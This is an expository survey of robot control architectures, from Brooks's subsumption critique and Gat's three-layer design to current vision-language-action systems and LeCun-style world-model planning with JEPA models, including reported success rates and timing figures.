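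In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) grants that machines can do a surprising amount this way and asks where the approach stops working. Kirsh uses the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which a player can finish without planning because the pieces on the table show what fits and a correct move never spoils a later one. The approach suits tasks like this, where enough cues are in view and no mistake is irreversible. It works less well when the relevant facts are out of view. To make tea for guests, for example, someone has to know how many are coming and whether the loaded tray will stay stable on the way to the parlour.

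Kirsh has a similar worry about perception. A robot that retraces its steps sees its landmarks from the other side. He thinks that to recognise them, it needs a record of each landmark that doesn't depend on viewpoint.

Learning raises the same difficulty. A controller that finds a drinks can by looking for a red streak and a shiny curved surface won't help the robot find a coffee cup, which has neither. The two objects resemble each other only when the robot describes them more abstractly.

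Robot builders can now deal with part of this problem by training a neural network on many objects, so that the robot can grasp new ones. The network has to form internal features that cans and cups share, which supports Kirsh's claim that generalising requires representation. This doesn't show that the robot needs concepts in Kirsh's full sense, meaning ideas that it can combine and apply to things that aren't present.

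### What Brooks meant by "without representation"

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks says that he rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed partial models that serve a particular task. Many critics thought he rejected internal models altogether, a criticism he calls invalid. In his 1986 paper, he had already called map-making crucial and listed route planning and reasoning about objects among the abilities that later layers should add.

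Maja Mataric's robot Toto had a partial model of this kind. It followed the walls of an office until it detected a landmark, such as a corridor. A small unused program then assigned itself to that landmark and formed links to the programs for neighbouring ones. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the program for that place. The activation spread along the links, adding up the distance, and when it reached the program for Toto's current location, it indicated which way to go. The linked programs served as the map and also computed the route, so Toto had no separate planner.

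Most people would call this planning, and an activated landmark is hard to distinguish from an explicit goal. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and differ from it in lacking central control. If this is right, Brooks and the designers of ACE disagree mainly about whether one part of a system should direct the rest, and much less about whether the system should contain a model.

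Kirsh's remarks on control apply even to this milder position. A robot with a few simple drives can act on whichever is strongest, much as a hungry person might open the refrigerator and grab whatever appeals. But a household robot that makes a midnight snack has to balance taste, appearance, diet and other considerations, and Kirsh doubts that any fixed ranking could cover them. He thinks the robot would have to represent its desires to compare them.

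Kirsh raises a similar doubt about recovery from failure. When the robot Allen couldn't reach a goal, it picked another. A radio repairer whose usual fixes don't work tries to reason out the cause, because the same symptom can call for different repairs. A robot with a short list of fallback behaviours can't do this, and he doubts that a designer could write a long enough list.

Brooks said in 1991 that nobody could yet tell whether either subsumption or symbolic AI would scale up to very complex systems. Other researchers had started putting a reasoning system on top of a reactive one, but he expected this only to postpone the reasoning system's limitations a little.

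Brooks's own attempt at human-like intelligence was Cog, a humanoid upper body that his group worked on from 1993 until the early 2000s. It came nowhere near that goal. The approach did better at the simpler job of vacuuming floors. iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The early models covered a floor by reacting to bumps and walls. From 2015, the more expensive ones also built a map, and combining reactions with a map would have fit well with Brooks's 1986 plans.

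### Whether the loop needs a body

Brooks distinguishes a *situated* system, whose surroundings directly influence what it does, from an *embodied* one, which has a body and experiences the world through it. An airline reservation system is situated, because its answers change as the bookings change, but it has no body. A robot that sprays paint in a fixed pattern has a body but isn't situated, because it doesn't perceive the shape of the object it paints.

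He wanted AI systems to be both, partly because researchers can assume away noise and slipping wheels in a simulation without noticing, which is much harder to do with a physical robot. His other reason was that the symbols inside a machine have no meaning for it without physical contact with the world.

Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), accepts for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denies that they need robots to do so. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them are cheaper and require less specialised skill. Etzioni also thought robots drew attention from the central questions of AI to the mechanics of seeing and moving. His group at the University of Washington was building a "softbot", or software robot, that worked in the UNIX operating system. This work led them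 to study how an agent can plan with incomplete information and mix planning with execution.

Etzioni's case looks stronger now than it did in 1993. A coding agent such as Codex meets Brooks's definition of a situated system, since the result of each command influences the next command. It senses and acts in a real loop without a body. But working with files teaches it very little about friction or weight, so its success does not show whether a system needs a body to learn about physical things.

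In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch give the loop a more basic role than Brooks does, who treats it mainly as a way to build intelligent machines. They hold that cognition consists of the interaction between an organism and its surroundings, a position known as *enactivism*. In their view, what counts as an organism's world depends partly on what its body can do and what it has done before, so the organism doesn't build an inner copy of a world that already existed in finished form.

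One of their examples is an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and let them see only under controlled conditions. Some kittens walked around while pulling others in a carriage, so both groups had much the same visual experience. After a few weeks, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, while those that had been pulled bumped into things and fell over edges. The result is good evidence that kittens need to move themselves to learn to use their eyes, but weaker evidence about machines, which can learn in other ways.

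### Learning from experience

Brooks and his students wrote most of their robots' behaviours by hand. One exception was a six-legged robot on which each leg's modules learned when to be active, using a switch on the belly as negative feedback. After about 20 trials per leg, spread over a minute or two, the robot walked with a steady gait. But it learned only to coordinate behaviours it already had. The group also tried to produce new behaviours through simulated evolution, and failed.

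In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that an AI agent should learn from what happens when it acts, over months or years. They say that developers are running out of high-quality human data in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a system that only imitates people can't discover much that people don't already know. They want the agent's rewards to come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks, and to depend less on whether a person approves of an answer.

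Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

This is quite far from Brooks's position. AlphaProof has no body and began with human knowledge, and Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with a world model. But they share his view that a system should learn about the world by acting in it and getting feedback. AlphaProof is also a favourable example, because a proof checker can check its work quickly and reliably, using few resources. An agent that gives health advice might wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and many other things could have affected the outcome.

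In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) predicts that humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars that investors and technology companies are spending to train them. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

Brooks's main argument concerns touch. Companies hope to train robots largely on videos of people doing things with their hands, but a video doesn't record how hard the fingers press or when an object starts to slip. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and someone with numbed fingertips struggles to pick up and light a match, even while watching closely. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had spent decades learning to capture those signals, and that nobody has done comparable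 work for touch.

This is close to his complaint from the 1980s that researchers gave a program two facts about a chair and left out the problem of seeing it. He thinks they now give a robot pictures of hands and leave out what the hands feel. The new argument is narrower because it counts only against learning dexterity from video. A company could avoid the problem by fitting its robots with touch sensors and training them on the readings.

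It is hard to say how long this would take. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that new research ideas need ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. If learning from touch is still at that early stage, dexterous humanoids are unlikely before the mid-2030s, though that date rests on a rule of thumb. Brooks's claim that video alone cannot teach a robot to use its hands as well as a person is easier to test, since a robot that learned this way would refute it.

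## Layered designs with a slow planner above a fast controller

Several groups were already putting a reasoning system on top of a reactive one when Brooks questioned the idea in 1991. They thought the advocates of planning and the advocates of reaction were both right, but about different timescales. A robot has to correct its course many times a second, which no planner of the time could do. It also has to decide where to go next, which a rule for avoiding obstacles can't do. People face the same range of timescales. *Hierarchical Control*, part of an AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the example of a student who has minutes to answer an exam question but may have chosen the course for the sake of a career.

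### Three layers divided by memory

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes how the design came about. One forerunner was Tooth, a 30-centimetre robot from 1989 that picked up styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. Its upper layers advised the lower ones, whereas upper layers in subsumption override the signals of lower ones. Tooth and an outdoor robot with similar software ran dozens of trials without failing, but changing either robot's task required rewriting its program.

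Three groups solved this problem more or less independently by adding a planner and a component to connect it to the reactive part. Connell, who had built Herbert, developed one version, Erann Gat of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory another, and Peter Bonasso a third. James Firby had already outlined the arrangement in his 1989 thesis at Yale. Bonasso's group later adopted Firby's language for writing flexible routines, and their version became known as 3T.

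Gat argues that separate groups all arrived at three-part designs because of how robots use internal state. A plan is a form of internal state that depends on the world being a certain way when each step begins. If one step goes wrong, the robot may carry out the next in the wrong circumstances. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", because someone has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop button.

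Brooks's remedy was to rely on the sensors and store as little as possible, but sensors are unreliable too. A sonar pulse that hits a smooth wall at an angle can bounce away from the robot, which then fails to detect the wall. A robot that remembered the wall from a moment earlier would be less likely to drive into it.

The three-layer architecture deals with this by sorting programs according to what they store:

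| Layer | What it stores | Time allowed for a computation | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | As little as possible, and only briefly | Short and fixed | Runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall |
| Sequencer | The past, such as which doors the robot has tried | Less than the situation takes to change | Picks the next behaviour and its settings |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future, such as a route | No limit | Makes plans and answers questions from the sequencer |

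The layers run at the same time, and the robot may switch behaviours several times while the deliberator works on a single problem. The controller also has to detect when a behaviour has failed. Gat thought nobody could write behaviours that never fail on a real robot, but that a designer could make sure the controller detects the failures so that the layers above can respond.

The versions differed in which layer was in charge. In 3T, the planner hands plans down to the sequencer. In Gat's version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer runs the robot and calls the deliberator when it needs something, such as a route. ACE resembles 3T in that its strategy layers direct everything below them.

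Gat's main example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot about 30 centimetres across that entered a contest in 1993. In one event, Alfred had to find and deliver a coffeepot, with an accurate map of a maze but no information about its own position. It drove up to the nearest object and followed the surface for two metres to check that it was a wall. It then kept following the wall, and after each turn the deliberator compared the sequence of turns so far with the map, until only one position fitted. From then on, the deliberator planned routes between places where the coffeepot might be.

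Alfred's controller did have a little memory. While following a wall, it ignored any sonar reading much longer than the last distance it had accepted, because the pulse had probably bounced away. If Alfred travelled two metres without a believable reading, it stopped, so old information could mislead it only for a short distance.

Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, and one person had written all the contest software in three days. Its deliberator tried every possibility, which was feasible because the maze was small. Gat took this as a point in the architecture's favour, since a very basic planner was enough once the other layers handled the details. But Alfred also had the help of a correct map and walls everywhere to follow, and someone had to tell it when a coffeepot was near because it couldn't detect one.

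Gat based the three layers on experience with real robots rather than theory. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. He noted that a planner could in principle be fast enough to run inside the controller, which would return the robot to a sense-plan-act design. The case for layers therefore depends on planners remaining slow relative to changes in the surroundings.

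### How far a hand moves between decisions

Large neural networks are often slow in this sense. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. One of the first, Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023, handled this whole process with a single network, and its largest version produced only one to three actions a second.

The distance a hand covers between decisions is its speed divided by the number of decisions per second. At 1 metre a second and 8 decisions a second, it moves 12.5 centimetres between decisions, which is more than the width of most coffee mugs. At 200 decisions a second it moves 5 millimetres, and at 1,000 it moves 1 millimetre.

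These figures understate the problem, because a decision is already out of date when it arrives. Suppose a network takes an eighth of a second to make each decision and starts the next one only when it has finished the last. When a decision is ready, the hand has moved 12.5 centimetres since the camera took the picture. The robot then acts on that decision for another eighth of a second, and by the end the hand is 25 centimetres from where it was in the picture.

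A robot can compensate for infrequent decisions by moving slowly. If it makes 8 decisions a second and moves its hand at 5 centimetres a second, the hand travels about 6 millimetres between decisions, which is precise enough for many objects on a table. This doesn't work when the robot starts to fall, because it can't slow the fall while it decides what to do.

A robot's control loop can also be slow even when its motors receive commands at a high rate. Many networks output a *chunk*, a series of future movements based on a single observation. If a chunk holds 50 movements for the next second and the robot carries out all of them before using a new observation, its motors receive 50 commands a second but it corrects itself only once a second. Between corrections, it runs in open loop. Developers can reduce the problem by replacing each chunk before it runs out, but then the network has to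 run more often.

### Four current designs

Layered designs usually put a large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and was trained on large amounts of both, above a smaller, faster network that moves the robot. Xu recommends similarly pairing a language-model planner with specially trained controllers when a robot must meet strict time limits. Some developers call the fast part System 1 and the slow part System 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

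| System | What the upper part passes down | Runs per second | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 02 (2026) | Lists of numbers, then target positions for the joints | 7–9 for the top network in the original Helix; 200 and 1,000 for the two below | Top two networks together in the original Helix; lowest separately |
| NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025) | Internal features of a vision-language model | 10 and 120 | Together |
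| Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 (2026) | Instructions in words | 50 motor commands in the first version (2025) | As separate models |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) | The name of a subtask, in words | 50 motor commands, in one-second chunks | One network does both jobs |

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, introduced the first version of its Helix model in 2025. In *Helix*, the company explains that it split the model into a slow planner, System 2, and a fast controller, System 1, so that each could run at its own best speed. When two robots work together, for instance, System 1 can adjust to the partner's movements while System 2's goal stays the same. *Figure Helix*, an unofficial profile of the model, gives System 2's rate as 7 to 9 times a second. System 2 outputs a *latent vector*, a list of numbers whose meaning the two networks learn during training.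 Figure trained them together, so errors in the robot's movements could change what System 2 put in the vector.

Helix controlled only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a version that also controls the legs and adds a third network, System 0, for balance and contact. System 1 takes in camera images, touch and joint positions, and outputs target positions for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns these into motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this small network, which has 10 million parameters, in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

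Figure's main demonstration is a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions without human help. The video doesn't show how often the robot fails. The company published a success rate for the next version, Helix 2.5, in September 2026. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in its training data. By Figure's own count, which nobody has independently reviewed, it completed 56 per cent of the tasks, compared with 9 per cent for a similar model that had not first trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour. The comparison is evidence that this training helps, but doesn't test whether the division into layers does.

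NVIDIA supplies GR00T to other robot makers. NVIDIA says it trained GR00T N1 on first-person video of people, real and simulated robot movements, and synthetic data. The company says the model beat leading imitation-learning models in simulated tests with several types of robot and carried out two-handed household tasks on two real humanoids. Later versions kept a vision-language model as the top layer. The Tech Revolutionist (2025) describes the one in N1.6, Cosmos Reason, as a reasoning model for interpreting ambiguous instructions. In 2026 NVIDIA offered N1.7 for commercial use and previewed N2, which it says succeeds at more than twice as many tasks as the leading VLAs.

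Google DeepMind separates the parts more clearly. Its *embodied-reasoning* model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans multi-step tasks, and a separate VLA carries out each step. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that ER 2 can also call tools, such as Google Search or developer-written functions, and can work on the next step while the robot carries out the current one. The robot therefore doesn't have to pause to plan after every step, much as ATLANTIS kept moving while its deliberator worked.

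Google's own results for the Gemini Robotics 2 VLA varied widely by task. A humanoid picked up objects from a table in 68.4 per cent of attempts and from the floor in 45.7 per cent. With a different pair of hands, it succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in. A better planner wouldn't help much with screwing in the bulb, because the robot would still fail nearly two times out of three even when the planner chose the right step.

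Version 2.5 followed in November 2026. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports Google's claim that the new version succeeds 30 to 100 per cent more often than its predecessor, depending on the task. In two Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoid robots took loose parts from bins and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed. The reasoning model tracked the workflow, and the action model controlled the arms and hands. The company reports a success rate of 96 per cent. This is the best published result for any of these systems, but the job was repetitive and the robots had extra training beforehand.

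Google also offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* explains that many robots have to work without network delays or without any connection. If the planner runs in a distant data centre, a dropped connection cuts the robot off from its next instruction. Losing the controller halfway through an arm movement is much more dangerous.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 uses one network as both planner and controller. The network first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then outputs the movements to carry it out. The company reported that π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, although it still made mistakes. Physical Intelligence has since released newer models.

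These results don't show which arrangement is best, because the companies used different robots and tasks and each set its own criteria for success. A 56 per cent success rate on whole household chores could be a greater achievement than 96 per cent on factory trays.

The names System 1 and System 2 can also be misleading, because a robot with a "System 2" doesn't necessarily plan ahead as Shakey did. According to Figure, System 2 in Helix looks at the scene, interprets the instruction and selects the next behaviour several times a second, which is the job of Gat's sequencer. Google's ER 2 is closer to Gat's deliberator, because it works out a series of steps in advance.

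### What an instruction in words leaves out

An instruction like "pick up the cup" omits most of what the planner could get from the camera image, such as where to grip the cup, how full it is and whether the handle looks cracked. The controller has its own cameras and can work out some of this itself, but it is usually the smaller network and may not recognise a crack as a reason to be careful.

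A vector can carry far more information than a short written instruction. If a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a ten-token instruction can carry at most about 170. A vector of 512 16-bit numbers can hold up to 8,192 bits. These are upper limits for a hypothetical robot, and a network might use only a small part of its vector's capacity. Still, the vector can represent things that have no convenient name, such as the exact angle of a handle. A longer instruction can add detail, but the model has to write it one token at a time, which makes a slow planner slower.

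Words have practical advantages over vectors. A person can read the instruction, record it or type in a different one. A developer can also replace the planner without retraining the controller, as long as the new planner gives the same kind of instructions. A controller can't use latent vectors from a planner it wasn't trained with.

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the argument for readable text further than Google does. Its planner and controller run as separate processes that communicate through text files. The planner writes a task into a file, a supervising program picks it up and runs it on the robot, and the result goes back into the file. Neither process depends on the other's code. Liu and colleagues report that the same scheme worked with more than 19 types of robot, some of them simulated.

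They are particularly concerned with what the controller reports back. In their opening example, a gripper closes on empty air. The controller reports that it completed the movement and the planner records that its request went through without an error, but the cup is still on the table. This can happen whether the planner sends its instruction in words or as a vector. The planner needs evidence about the cup, not just a message that the arm has stopped moving. For the same reason, Gat wanted the controller to detect its own failures.

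Detecting and retrying failed steps can considerably improve the success rate of a long task. If a plan has ten steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the robot notices every failure and can retry each step once, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 90 per cent. This assumes that failures are independent and that a failed attempt does no damage, such as breaking a glass by dropping it.

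Google's ER 2 uses video of the robot to judge how a task is going. According to Google figures reported by Innovation Post, it placed a task's progress in the correct one of five bands, such as 0 to 20 per cent complete, in 57.4 per cent of cases. It was better at identifying when an action should end, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for deciding when to start the next step, but a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 96 centimetres in that time, so the lower network has to decide when to close the fingers.

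### The case for one network

The main argument for training everything together is that a designer who separates two parts has to decide what passes between them before knowing what they will need. Figure applies this argument to the robot's body, where a load in the arms changes the robot's balance and a step changes what it can reach. Humanoids with separate controllers for walking and for handling objects tend to walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and walk again. In the dishwasher demonstration, the robot walked while carrying dishes. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

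Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system, but it consists of three networks that run at different rates. Figure's argument for a single system works against separate controllers for the arms and legs, but it is much weaker against a slow planner above a fast controller, since Helix 02 uses that design.

A latent vector has another advantage over instructions in words: it allows the two networks to be trained end to end. If a robot crushes a paper cup, training can trace the error back through the vector and adjust the upper network so that it passes on something about how fragile the cup is. Training can't trace an error through a choice of words this way, because the words don't change gradually as the network's settings change, so developers have to label the subtasks by hand or let the planner try different instructions and reward the ones that work.

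Liu and colleagues object that a single network makes failures hard to diagnose. When the robot misses the cup, nobody can easily tell whether it misjudged the cup's position, chose the wrong movement or carried out the right one badly. Readable subtasks can show that the robot was trying to pick up the correct cup, but not why its fingers missed.

Training on robot movements can also damage the knowledge that made the large model worth using. Robot data is scarce and narrow compared with the text and images that vision-language models train on. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that error signals from a newly added action network made the model above it worse at following instructions, and began blocking those signals. NVIDIA froze the vision-language model in GR00T N1.5 to protect its understanding of language, although it had trained both parts of N1 together. A frozen model can't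 learn to pass on how fragile a cup is, so the network below has to extract this from what the model already provides.

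## Planning inside a learned model of the world

A robot can have a slow planner and a fast controller without being able to predict what its own movements will do. Networks such as π0.5 map camera images and a subtask directly to a series of movements. The fourth position on thought and action makes prediction central. Its supporters agree with ACE's designers that a system should simulate actions before taking them, but they think the system has to use sensory experience, such as video and recordings of robots at work, to learn how the world responds.

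### Thought as simulated action

Some theories of the human mind take a similar view. Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University, argued in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002) that thinking reuses the brain systems for moving and perceiving. He assumed that the brain can start an action while suppressing the movement, that it can activate its sensory areas from within, as when someone pictures a face, and that it learns which perceptions usually follow which actions. A suppressed action can then trigger the perception of its likely result, which prompts another suppressed action, and so on. Someone planning a walk to the bakery imagines the turns and sights in order, and may remember a closed road before leaving the house.

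Experiments on imagined movement fit this account. People take about as long to imagine walking to a target as to walk there. This suggests that imagining a movement uses some of the same mechanisms as making it, but the result is weaker evidence about abstract thought, such as checking a tax return.

The philosopher Rick Grush, in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004), thought that suppressed commands weren't enough. A command tells muscles to contract, and something has to work out where the arm will end up. He proposed that the brain contains *emulators*, which receive a copy of each command and predict the feedback from the body. During a movement, the brain combines the prediction with what it senses:

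estimate = prediction + K × (sensed − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1. If the emulator predicts that the hand has moved 10 centimetres, the senses indicate 14 and K is 0.25, the estimate is 11. In Grush's account, mental imagery occurs when the brain sets K to 0, ignoring the senses and running on predictions alone. The emulator, which engineers would call a world model, therefore helps the brain control real movements and also lets it imagine them.

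### Searching for the cheapest plan

A planner with a world model uses a function f to predict the next state, s' = f(s, a), from a state s and an action a. A cost function C measures how bad a state is, and the horizon H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Starting from the current state, the planner applies f repeatedly to a candidate plan (a₁, a₂, …, a_H) to predict the final state ŝ_H, and looks for the plan that minimizes C(ŝ_H). Some versions also add the costs of the states along the way.

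The system then carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again from there. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

Suppose a trolley has to stop 4 metres away. Its state is its position x and speed v, and each action changes the speed by a metres per second. With one-second steps, the model is v' = v + a and x' = x + v'. The cost is (x − 4)² + v², so it is lowest when the trolley is standing still at the target. The planner compares two plans with a horizon of 3:

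| Plan | Predicted positions | Final speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −3 | 3, 6, 6 | 0 | 4 |
| +2, 0, −2 | 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

The planner picks the second plan, and the trolley carries out its first action, +2. But the wheels slip, and the sensors show the trolley at 1 metre, moving at 1 metre per second. If it kept to the old plan, it would finish at 1 metre, rolling backwards, with a cost of 10. A new search finds the plan +1, −1, −1, which takes the trolley to 3 metres and then 4, where it stops. The model was wrong about the wheels both times, but replanning limits the error to one step at a time.

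A real planner has many more than two candidate plans. With 10 possible actions per step and a horizon of 5 steps, it has 100,000. Many systems use the *cross-entropy method*, which samples plans at random, keeps the best few, samples new plans close to those, and repeats.

### LeCun's six modules

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent designed around this procedure. LeCun, then at Meta, called the work a position paper, and it reports no experiments. The agent has six modules, which could work as follows in a robot that has to put a mug in a dishwasher.

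The *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task, such as by focusing perception on the mug and the rack. *Perception* estimates the current state of the kitchen from the sensors. The *actor* proposes a sequence of movements, and the *world model* predicts the states that would follow. The *cost* module rates those states with a single number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort. *Short-term memory* stores the current and predicted states and their costs.

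The cost module combines a fixed intrinsic cost function with a trainable *critic* that predicts the function's future values, according to course slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2024). If the robot puts the mug down at the very edge of the counter, nothing bad happens within the planning horizon, but a critic that has learned from earlier breakages can still give that state a high cost.

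According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would alter its output. The agent can therefore trace a high cost back through the world model to the actions that led to it and adjust them, instead of sampling candidate actions as the cross-entropy method does.

LeCun distinguishes two ways of acting. In Mode 1, the actor goes directly from the perceived state to an action, as a reactive controller does. In Mode 2, it uses the world model to search for a good plan before acting. The agent can use the results of Mode 2 to train the actor, so that a task that first needed planning becomes automatic, much as driving does for people. In lecture slides, LeCun (2023) compares planning by minimising energy to Kahneman's System 2. This System 2 looks ahead, unlike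 the one in Figure's Helix.

LeCun also proposed a type of world model called the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and the model predicts the next list rather than the next image. A JEPA can therefore represent a passing car while leaving out details that a model predicting images would have to account for, such as every leaf on a tree.

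### Sixteen seconds per action

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested part of this design on robot arms. The group, mostly at Meta and including LeCun, first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by having it predict the representations of missing patches. The encoder received no information about actions at this stage.

The group then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict the effects of a robot's actions. They trained it on under 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, including failed attempts. Each action was a list of seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

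A person gave the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner then searched for actions that minimized the difference between the predicted representation and that of the photograph. At each step, it sampled 800 actions, refined them over 10 rounds and carried out the best, which took 16 seconds on one graphics processor. The same search with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took 4 minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples.

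Assran and colleagues ran the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up a cup in 65 per cent of attempts and a box in 25 per cent. When the task was to pick up the object and move it, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with the cup and 65 per cent with the box. Octo, a network trained to imitate the recordings, succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts or fewer on each of the four tasks. There were only ten attempts per task in each laboratory, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

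However, the planner planned only one action ahead in the timed tests, and it had considerable help with longer tasks. For picking up and moving an object, people gave it two intermediate photographs, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. In effect, people had worked out the overall plan, and the robot searched for each movement within it. The whole task took 18 steps, or nearly five minutes of computing at 16 seconds per step. The group also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

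### Longer plans in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which develops world models. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation. The company argues in its statement of aims, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), that generative methods work badly on sensor data because so much of it is unpredictable.

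Five researchers who list AMI among their affiliations, including LeCun, have since tried to remove the need for people to supply intermediate goals. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top model plans towards the final goal in large steps. Its first predicted state becomes the goal for the model below, and so on down to the lowest, which plans the movements.

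In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. A one-level planner based on *LeWorldModel* (2026) succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts, while H-JEPA, with three levels, succeeded in 73 per cent and used less computing. H-JEPA's upper levels had learned to represent the robot's place in the maze but not the position of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. This gave the planner a better measure of progress, because a robot can be close to its goal with its legs in the wrong pose. Without intermediate goals, however, the three-level model succeeded in at most 22 per cent of attempts, even with this better measure. A comparison planner that worked in stages but represented the world in the same way at every level reached only a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate. The large gain therefore depended on combining intermediate goals with different representations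 at different levels.

Adding levels didn't always help. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63 per cent, and the three-level planner did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. Zhang and colleagues also used recordings of real robots, but only to compare the planner's proposed movements with a human operator's. They haven't yet reported the planner controlling a physical robot.

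Those recordings exposed a weakness in learning by prediction alone. The room changed between recordings but not within them, so the model could predict well by encoding the room and ignoring the robot. A planner using this model performed no better than an arm that never moved. The group fixed this by adding *inverse dynamics*, which trains the model to infer the action that came between two successive states. The model can't do this unless it represents the robot. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) extends the idea to a sequence of actions between a first and a last state. At least for these models, learning what matters in a scene depended on information about action.

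Planning at several levels still takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the standard method starts from 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* replaces these rounds with a network that proposes plans in one pass, then uses the world model to pick the best one. This is a partial version of LeCun's idea that planning can turn into habit.

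*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger single-level model. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts RoboJEPA among AMI's projects, but the paper comes from FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, and its academic partners. The largest version has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for V-JEPA 2's action model, and the group trained it on 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 types of robot. The model received one photograph of the final result and none of the intermediate stages.

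The group tested it on a real arm alongside two of Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action models, which received instructions in words:

| Success rate (%) | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| π0.5 | 5 | 0 | 53 |
| π0-FAST | 22 | 12 | 40 |

Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the systems directly, because they were trained differently and given different kinds of goal. They suspect the other two models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in their training data. Still, RoboJEPA failed almost three times out of four on the task that most needed multi-step planning. It also took several seconds to make each plan, even with multiple processors, which is too slow for tasks that need fast reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

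The results improved predictably with the amount of computing used in training. In simulation, models first learned to reach a position and, soon after, to move while holding an object. Getting round an obstacle took roughly ten times as much computing as simple reaching, and pushing an object towards a target took about a hundred times as much. But the models' prediction error was approaching a floor, so bigger models trained in the same way may not improve much further.

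### Practising in imagination

A system can also use a world model to practise. The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, train a policy on experience simulated by the model. The policy then acts without searching for a plan, which LeCun calls Mode 1.

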